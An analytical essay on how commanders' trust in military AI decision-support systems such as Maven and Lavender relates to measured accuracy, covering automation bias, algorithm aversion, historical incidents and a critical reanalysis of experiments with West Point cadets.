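# Trust and explainability in military AI: why commanders' confidence may not track measured improvement

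## How AI recommendations reach a commander, and what trusting them means

A military decision-support system is software that gives people information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for example to help air-defence crews detect aircraft and missiles. Newer systems rely on machine learning, so their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. They pick out possible targets in drone video and satellite images, rank them and suggest which weapon to use. The United States has the Maven Smart System, Ukraine has Delta, and Israel has Gospel and Lavender. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, have had more public attention, but Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that decision-support software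 may have more influence on how armies use force.

A strike recommended by these systems still needs approval from a commander, the officer responsible for it. The commander has to decide how far to rely on the software, because accepting bad advice may kill civilians or friendly troops, and rejecting good advice may leave a missile launcher free to fire. Tests can measure how often a system is right, and developers can improve that rate, but a commander's confidence also depends on other things and may not rise with it.

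### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. "Maven" now covers several AI programmes, including software for automatic target recognition, and the Maven Smart System is the platform where users see the results. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents on one map. In 2024, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by CSIS.

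Computer-vision models in the system find and label objects in images. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, process text and the output of the other software. Palantir's documents list assistants that answer questions, a tool for analysing uploaded files, and another for building new functions without writing code. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield in ordinary English, receives proposed courses of action and moves one forward. The demonstration illustrated planned features, so it is weak evidence of what officers do today. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

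Maven's main attraction is the labour it saves. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By March 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters in charge of a region or a function) was using Maven, and a memo from the deputy defence secretary that month made it a permanent budget programme (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves,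 and officials say it processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

### One target, from sensor to approval

Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. (The launcher is invented; the steps follow published descriptions of US practice.)

In the first step, detection, a computer-vision model marks the launcher with a yellow box on a user's screen. An intelligence analyst then confirms or corrects the label. At this stage the launcher is one of perhaps thousands of detections, and a commander probably sees at most a symbol on a map.

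Next the analyst combines the detection with other intelligence, such as intercepted radio traffic or last week's satellite pass. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before these tools his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that language models can also be used at this stage to take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. The commander receives a conclusion, for example that the launcher has returned to the same warehouse three nights running. Unless the staff label their products carefully, the commander cannot tell whether an analyst or a model wrote it.

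The staff then nominate the launcher as a target and rank it against others. In an air campaign, the nominations go onto the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in recent practice staffs have built this list mostly with spreadsheets and slides, which leaves different headquarters with different versions, and it recommends using an AI system instead. Maven does rank weapons for a given target. An algorithm proposes aircraft or artillery units, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A commander can therefore receive one ranking of targets by importance and another of weapons by convenience. Software helps produce the weapon ranking and sometimes the target ranking.

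Before the commander approves a strike, military lawyers advise on whether the launcher is a lawful target, and the staff estimate how many civilians the strike might harm. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, would let AI assist with these judgements but never replace the people who make them. The commander sees the legal opinion and the estimate, both of which assume that the earlier steps were correct. If the truck identified as a launcher is really a crane, the lawyer has assessed the wrong object.

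The commander then approves, refuses or asks for more information. If the commander approves, Maven can send the target and the firing order directly to the artillery's control software. Analysts later use new imagery to assess the damage.

The time this takes varies widely. The standard cycle for planned air strikes runs 72 hours, including about 24 for target development and nomination. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco contrast this deliberate targeting with dynamic targeting, which uses a small reserve of on-call aircraft to handle unexpected targets. Many people have looked at a deliberate target before it reaches the commander, and the original AI detection may be old and well checked. In dynamic targeting, the commander's decision can come minutes after the detection.

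The path from an AI detection to a commander's order can be short. In 2019, US special forces in Syria were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander ordered a strike on it. Two of the three men inside died and the third lost an arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the survivor told reporters they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified it. "The AI was right" can therefore mean different things at different steps, and a detection test measures only the first step, whether the software finds what is there.

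### What officials and reporters have said about the war with Iran

The war that the US military calls Operation Epic Fury began at the end of February 2026. In a sworn declaration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirms that the declaration is authentic. In September Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, Harper reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that AI tools could do hours or days of work in seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

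Press reports go further, but their sourcing is thinner. Unnamed people familiar with US operations told CNN that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). According to a 2026 essay for Georgia Tech by Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, the Washington Post reported that the military combined Claude with Maven to find and prioritise targets in real time and struck 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. When Lyngaas wrote, it was still unclear whether AI had any part in the strike that hit a girls' school at Minab.

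Even the identity of the language model is disputed. Stanley's declaration credited a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, according to Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*. Stanley was defending xAI in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power its data centre, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed the company. Another official, Emil Michael, has said that the department had relied on one AI vendor in its classified systems, and CSIS names Anthropic as the supplier of Maven's language models up to then. Both models may have been running at once. According to IBTimes UK's *US Reportedly Dropped '2,000 Munitions at 2,000 Distinct Targets' in Iran*, Stanley's filing does not specify whether Grok listed targets, ranked options that people had prepared or just processed text. The Pentagon has since broken with Anthropic over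 the company's limits on the use of Claude. The model can change while the screen stays the same, and an officer's experience with the old model is then a poor guide to the new one.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes across the whole force. That average doesn't show how long any one commander had, because many officers approve strikes in parallel and staffs may prepare targets well in advance. None of the wartime figures records how many of the targets were what the military took them to be. Much of the public case for Maven also lacks accuracy figures. Crifasi calls time the most compelling measure of AI in targeting, and CSIS claims that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour but gives no error rate. These numbers give an officer little evidence of whether the recommendations have become more accurate.

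### Why the systems are opaque

Older decision-support software followed explicit rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who doubts the answer can check the formula.

A machine-learning system has no such formula to check. To build a detector of missile launchers, engineers collect thousands of labelled images. The program classifies each image, compares its answer with the label and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After many repetitions it recognises launchers well. Its makers can read all of its millions of weights and repeat any calculation exactly. But no single weight stands for "launcher", and the effect of each depends on the others, so even a complete record of the arithmetic does not give a person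 a reason they could evaluate. Secrecy makes the system harder for outsiders to understand, but lifting it would not solve this problem. Language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale, with billions of weights, and many generate words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in the input can produce very different outputs. He also said that it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. Oliverio (2026) reports his testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

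In Maven, a recommendation can pass through several models and many data feeds before anyone reads it. Probasco counts at least 21 companies that helped develop the 18th Airborne Corps version, and the integrator swapped suppliers in and out. An engineer who understands one component well may have little idea what the next one does with its output.

Some specialists want to keep opaque methods out of targeting. Crifasi describes a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* that assessed AI methods for targeting and dismissed two, random forests and generative adversarial networks, because they provide no justification for their results. (A random forest takes a vote among many small decision trees. A person can read each tree but can't easily follow the combined result of hundreds.) He calls this a legal showstopper, since commanders answer for the lawfulness of a strike. Yet he also recommends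 deep learning for detecting targets, which is at least as opaque as a random forest. Applied consistently, his rule would exclude the kind of computer vision that makes Maven useful. A more workable reading is that opacity matters less where an analyst can check the output directly, as with a box drawn around a truck, and more where nobody can, as with a judgement about what an enemy intends.

### Commanders, analysts and operators

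Reports about "human oversight" often treat several jobs as one. An analyst examines the intelligence and validates the labels, an operator uses the system to move a target through the workflow and pair it with a weapon, and the commander approves. Public demonstrations of Maven show one user picking a target, choosing a weapon and ordering the strike, which makes the three roles look like one person's job. In the version Probasco describes, the software sends a request up the chain of command and can tailor what each user sees to their role and clearance.

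Most experiments on trust in AI study people who are not commanders, so their results may not apply to commanders. An analyst compares hundreds of labels with the images behind them and soon learns what the software gets wrong. A commander sees fewer cases, already filtered by staff, and may never learn that a given target was a mistake. Commanders' legal responsibility might make them more cautious than the people in these experiments, but their distance from the data might make them more accepting, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

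A commander who approves the strike on the launcher is also trusting the analyst who checked the detector's output, the lawyer and the procedure that connects them, as well as the detector itself. Lindsay argues that the success of such systems in war depends more on the organisations that use them than on the technology. A good staff can catch a bad recommendation, but it needs time, and commanders want the system for its speed. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who testified at the same hearing as Chapa, said that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

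### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual starting point for defining trust is *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is needed only when something is at stake and the result is in doubt.

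Reliance is whether a person acts on the system's output. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An officer with little trust in the software may follow a recommendation because there is no time to check it. Another may trust the software and still verify every target because the rules require it. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe decisions to measure reliance.

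A system's trustworthiness is the degree to which it deserves trust. Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people can base their trust: how well the automation performs, how it works and what its designers built it to do. When a system is opaque, a commander lacks much of the information about how it works and has to rely more on test results, personal experience and the makers' reputation.

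Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and the developers then worked on it with them. If a detector's reliability differs between sun and fog, a soldier who trusts it equally in both is miscalibrated in at least one, even if that trust is right on average. In Lee and See's terms, trust that tracks such differences has resolution when it changes with real changes in capability, and specificity when it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

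The US defence department prefers the phrase "justified confidence", meaning confidence that rests on evidence such as testing. This differs from calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system actually is. An officer who assumes that all machines are right four times in five will be calibrated by luck when using a system with that accuracy, but has no good grounds for the confidence. Confidence can also be justified but poorly calibrated, as when an officer who has studied excellent test results from the desert badly misjudges how well the system will work in a forest.

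### Four outcomes of advice

When a system recommends a target, the recommendation is right or wrong and the officer follows or rejects it.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Officer follows it** | Strike on a valid target | Mistaken strike |
| **Officer rejects it** | Valid target lost | Mistaken strike avoided |

Automation bias, relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, adds cases to the top right cell. Algorithm aversion, relying on it less than its reliability warrants, adds cases to the bottom left. A single case in either cell doesn't prove bias or aversion, since even an officer with well-calibrated trust will sometimes follow wrong advice from a good system. Researchers therefore have to look at patterns over many decisions.

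Suppose a hypothetical system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Two officers each rate their trust in it at eight out of ten. Officer A works under fire and has a minute for each decision, while Officer B has an hour and can send a second drone for another look.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, followed | 76 | 58 |
| Wrong, followed | 14 | 2 |
| Right, rejected | 4 | 22 |
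| Wrong, rejected | 6 | 18 |
| Total followed | 90 | 60 |

A and B have identical questionnaire results, yet A acts on 50% more recommendations than B. A also makes more correct decisions, 82 to B's 76, while an officer who approved every recommendation would get 80. But A orders 14 mistaken strikes and B only two. Since A strikes 18 more valid targets than B and makes 12 more mistaken strikes, B's record is better if a mistaken strike is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed valid target (18 divided by 12). Most people would say it is when civilians are nearby, but perhaps not when the target is a launcher about to fire on a city.

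Results also depend on which recommendations an officer follows, not just how many. An officer who followed 60 recommendations picked at random would, on average, order 48 strikes on valid targets and 12 mistaken ones. B also follows 60 but makes only two mistaken strikes, because the second look helps B tell good recommendations from bad.

Suppose the developers release a new version, and tests find 90 recommendations in 100 correct, up from 80. If the tests resemble the conditions of use, an officer whose trust matched the old figure should now trust the system more. An officer who already expected 95 correct has no reason to trust the new version more, because that officer still overestimates it, by 5 rather than 15. An officer who expected 60 now underestimates it by 30 rather than 20. Whether trust should rise therefore depends on how much the officer trusted the system before and on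 what the tests measured. Actual trust may not follow this reasoning, and experiments have found officers and soldiers trusting systems both too much and too little.

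## Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias can make people act when they shouldn't, or fail to act when they should. Suppose the detector draws its yellow box around a crane and labels it a launcher. An analyst who passes the label on without looking at the shape inside the box makes an error of commission, which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues define in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* as following a system's recommendation and disregarding evidence against it. If the detector instead misses a real launcher in a corner of the frame, an analyst who has learned to look only where there are boxes scrolls past it and makes an error of omission. A commander has little chance of catching this error, because the launcher is never nominated as a target.

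Dobos and colleagues describe two reasons why people rely too much on machines. The first is that accepting a ready answer saves mental effort. The second, "moral buffering", is that a person who follows a machine can feel that the machine, or whoever authorised it, shares the blame if things go wrong.

In algorithm aversion, the opposite error, an analyst rejects a correct label because software produced it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that people may do this even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternative. It also suggests that aversion gets less attention than automation bias because AI errors often look plausible and because people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. A mistaken strike can lead to an inquiry, but if an officer rejects a valid target and the launcher fires the next day, people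 may never connect the two events.

Automation bias can decrease without aversion increasing, and vice versa, because automation bias occurs when the advice is wrong and aversion occurs when it is right. For example, a hypothetical officer who receives 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones might change behaviour in three ways.

| | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) |
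| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10 | 8 |
| More suspicious of everything | 4 | 24 |
| Better able to check | 4 | 4 |
| Trusts the system in fog, doubts it in sun | 16 | 24 |

An officer who is more suspicious of all the detector's advice accepts less wrong advice but rejects more right advice. A second drone or more time reduces both errors. Both increase in the last row, because the officer trusts the detector where it is poor and doubts it where it is good. Kahn and colleagues write that high automation bias necessitates low aversion. This is true of someone with a fixed level of trust in the machine, but someone whose trust varies with the wrong things can show both high bias and high aversion.

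### Seeing an error, and seeing none

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err, which helps to explain why people reject right advice. Any system in regular use will eventually err. If errors are independent, a detector that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 recommendations, and one that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance. An officer who loses faith in a detector at its first visible mistake will probably lose faith in both, and will hardly notice that the better one makes half as many mistakes.

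Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of automation-bias research, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison supports a slightly narrower claim, because the two kinds of aid differed in consistency as well as accuracy. A plausible explanation is that people stop looking for mistakes when they rarely catch one.

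A user with more automation bias can still make fewer mistakes if the aid is better. Imagine an aid that is wrong 20 times in 100, with a user who catches half of its errors, so 10 get through. A better aid is wrong five times in 100, and its more relaxed user catches only one of the five, so four get through. The second user is more biased but lets fewer errors through. But if bad weather makes the better aid wrong 20 times in 100 too, and its user still catches only one error in five, 16 get through.

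Users rely on a system less after they notice an error and more after a long run without noticing one, even if no one knows its error rate.

### Friend or enemy: the experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Russian and Chinese samples were urban. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using a guide to features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail.

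Participants began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly hidden. After their first answer, a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, offered an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still being tested and trained. They also randomised whether the advice was right. In a ninth, control condition, participants received no advice and gave no second answer.

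The description of the adviser's testing is the part of the experiment closest to a commander's position, since a commander also has to decide how much weight to give a claim that a system has passed its tests. The experiment varied this claim independently of whether the advice was correct, so "extensively tested" advice was wrong about as often as the rest, roughly half the time. Participants didn't know that, and it was reasonable for them to give tested advice more weight. The experiment measures how they responded to a claim about testing, but it doesn't show whether that response would make them more accurate with a system that really had passed its tests.

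When the advice came from an AI, the claim of extensive testing raised the rate of changed answers by only about 1.7 percentage points. The claim made little difference to participants whose general trust in AI was below the median, but those above the median changed their answers substantially more often when told the algorithm had been tested. If officers respond similarly, good test results will mostly persuade those who already trust AI.

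Participants were most willing to change their answer for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred an algorithm to a human when the adviser was still in training. Those who had done well in practice were less likely to change their answer. After AI advice, participants who got no practice answers right changed their answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

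Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI as a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

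The rate of changed answers can't show by itself that people with more AI background use advice more selectively, because the curve combines changes that followed right advice with changes that followed wrong advice. The 25% in the middle could be gullible, or could be sensibly letting a second opinion correct them. The appendix has better evidence. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This supports the idea of more selective use, at least among people who can't do the task well themselves.

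### The repeat at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are future Army officers. They emailed the survey to 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

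Cadets changed their answers less often than the public, in 6.5% of cases against 11.6%. The paper's descriptive tables give 14% and 23%, with no explanation for the discrepancy, so the gap between the groups is more certain than either group's rate. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was human or a machine made no significant difference to them. In the matched public sample, the claim about testing had almost no effect (11.7% against 11.4%).

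In the easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' study, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The researchers see this difference as a sign that military education can produce better calibrated trust.

The cadets showed less automation bias in this task, but the reason is much less clear. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), credits training, but nobody assigned cadets to be trained or untrained. The cadets also differed from the public sample in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public sample came from nine countries. Cadets were more often men and more often studied science or engineering. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice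 answers right. The public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice.

The study tried to address this with a regression that controlled for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background. Being a cadet still predicted accepting fewer wrong answers from the AI. But AI background predicted nothing, which fits poorly with the theory that knowing about AI protects people. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

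The cadets also relied on the AI less than their trust scores would suggest. They scored slightly higher than the public on the study's index of trust in AI, 0.61 against 0.59, but changed their answers only a little more than half as often. They were more excited about the technology and more convinced of its benefits, but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

### What the aversion figure counts

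Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They had predicted less aversion among cadets, so they count this as evidence against their hypothesis. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't make them more willing to take good advice. These figures probably don't measure aversion, but the result would be important for armed forces if they did.

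The problem lies in the definition of "followed". A participant followed advice, in the authors' coding, by switching to it. Someone whose first answer already matches the advice has nothing to switch. If such trials are in the data, the coding works like this:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Coded as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to right | Correct use |
| Wrong | Right | Stayed wrong | Algorithm aversion |
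| Right | Right | Stayed right | Algorithm aversion |
| Right | Wrong | Changed to wrong | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Stayed right | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong | Correct rejection |

In the third row, a cadet and an algorithm agree on the right answer, but the cadet is classified as averse to algorithms. The last row is just as odd, since a cadet who makes the same mistake as the algorithm is credited with rejecting it.

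To test for automation bias, the paper describes selecting cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests that the reported percentages also include cases in which the AI agreed. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, which makes 1,180 easy trials. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those trials had it, and the paper reports 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, and the paper reports 1,592. The reported totals therefore match roughly all the easy trials with AI advice. Because the advice was randomly right half the time, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials, or about 260 for the cadets, however accurate the participants were. The experiment certainly included cases of agreement, since a sample screen in the appendix shows an adviser saying "friendly"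 to a participant who had already answered "friendly".

The automation-bias figures also fit this reading. The cadets' 3.9% is 20 of 516 trials. If only about 258 of those trials had wrong advice, cadets followed it nearly 8% of the time. The study's regression, which uses only trials with wrong advice, gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates are more useful than 3.9% and 9.0%, although the public's rate is a little over twice the cadets' either way.

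The consequences are larger for aversion. The 44.4% is 229 cases, or almost nine in ten of the perhaps 258 in which the advice was right. But if the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, 77% of the time, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those 258 trials. Right advice could have corrected a mistake in only the other 59 or so, and cadets refused it in about 30 of them, or half. For the public, with 52% of first answers right, the same calculation gives about 304 refusals in 382 such trials, or 80%. On these assumptions, the cadets were considerably less averse than the public, as the authors had predicted.

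That last step is only a rough guess. The test rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft, so first answers were probably less accurate than in practice. If only 60% of them were right, the cadets' refusal rate would be 72%. All of this is inference from published totals, and only the trial-by-trial data could confirm it. But the 44.4% is not good evidence that cadets reject nearly half of the right advice they get, or that they are as averse as the public. The authors warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. They also could not measure errors of omission, because participants without advice had no chance to revise.

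### When soldiers ignore the labels

Dobos and colleagues found a different pattern in a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees watched short films in which they controlled a remote gun with a mouse and had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A person appeared with a weapon, a phone or a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels imitating those of an AI object detector, some of which were wrong.

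Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. But in one series of films, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera rather than a rifle.

The researchers had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and they suspect that this warning led some to ignore the labels. They also think that people prefer what they can see for themselves. Both explanations are plausible. A conscientious army would give its soldiers a similar warning, but if it makes them ignore the system, it prevents automation bias and also removes the benefit of good advice. However, with 81 participants, the estimates are imprecise, and the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. People can also judge films by eye, whereas a commander who receives a judgement about a network of phone contacts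 has nothing comparable to look at.

None of these participants was a commander, and no one's life depended on their answers. Three cases from real operations did have those stakes, but it is harder to establish what the people involved were thinking.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show how harmful aversion can be. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

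The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. They had also identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The system therefore held correct information that should have counted against an attack, but this doesn't show that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it.

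The difference affects the remedy. If the crew saw the right answer and disbelieved it, they needed more trust in Aegis. If they misread the display, or heard a colleague's false report and never looked, more trust might have changed nothing. They may even have believed that they were relying on the system. The shootdown is a case of under-reliance if that broadly means people relied on a system less than they should have, but it is a weak example of people rejecting advice because a machine gave it.

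### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks and classifies airborne objects and can engage them with little human input. It misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the operators accepted both classifications.

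The Patriot case is an obvious candidate for automation bias. The crews' task resembled the one in the aircraft experiments, except that they had no picture to compare with a guide. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because of an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

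How much of this was operator bias is debatable. Kahn and colleagues write that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with decisions higher up and not with the individual. They don't apply this to Patriot, but by that standard much of the excess reliance in 2003 came from the training and the settings. Even an operator with perfectly calibrated doubts would have had about a minute to act and instructions that favored trusting the system, so testing operators for automation bias wouldn't have revealed the problem.

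### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is the most disputed of the three cases. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call published an account of the system from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, summarises it for Fortune, which could not verify the sources. Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The sources said officers knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time but still spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

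The best-known figure comes from one source's account of his own practice. He said that he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, and that people often served as a "rubber stamp", according to Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024). The same passage says that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and were not required to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

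The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement it has since updated, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. It says an entry in the database cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. It also says its rules require a trained analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification, and an operational commander to decide whether to strike. But the IDF gives no figure for how long analysts spent on a name in the first weeks of the war, so it doesn't directly answer the 20-second claim.

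The two accounts are less opposed than they look, because a rule may exist and soldiers may still ignore it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds them partly consistent. The most useful later evidence is a Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald and based on interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. It reports that analysts' checks of recommended targets took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm it, but at the outset the requirement fell to one. In some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

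Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect", and cite a Post investigation that appears to be this one. The investigation undermines 20 seconds as a description of normal practice, but it also includes the claim that checkers sometimes confirmed only the target's sex, which is the most important part of the original story. A fairer conclusion is that checking varied widely between units and weeks, and that nobody outside the Israeli military knows how often it was perfunctory. The pressure to shorten checks is easy to see, since checking 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 185,000 hours at five hours each.

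If an analyst had contrary evidence within reach and didn't look because Lavender's score was high, that was automation bias. Kahn and colleagues offer another reading, that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. On that reading, commanders knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and chose how many mistaken deaths to tolerate, so better calibration would not have changed their decision. The reported lowering of the corroboration rule fits this second explanation, while the accounts of soldiers who skipped corroboration altogether fit either.

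The Post's sources say that some commanders in Israeli intelligence worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division that built these tools, and that the unit's leadership removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to the technology. Two audits gave some support to their doubts. One found that a language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been, and the other found that some systems for Arabic misunderstood key slang. An organisation cannot easily tell whether an officer is distrusting a good tool or a poor one, and if it removes everyone who resists, it loses people who might have caught its errors.

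The senior commanders may have had no chance to be biased toward algorithms or averse to them. An analyst could double-click on a prediction and see the information behind it, but senior commanders received reports with no indication of whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that the person preparing the report always knew. A commander in that position could trust or distrust the intelligence staff as a whole, but couldn't give a Lavender score more or less weight than an informant's report.

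## What a measured improvement tells a commander

When staff tell a commander that the latest version of a detector is "significantly more accurate" than the last one, they may mean that the difference is probably not due to chance, that it is large, or that the commander should act differently. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when the others are false.

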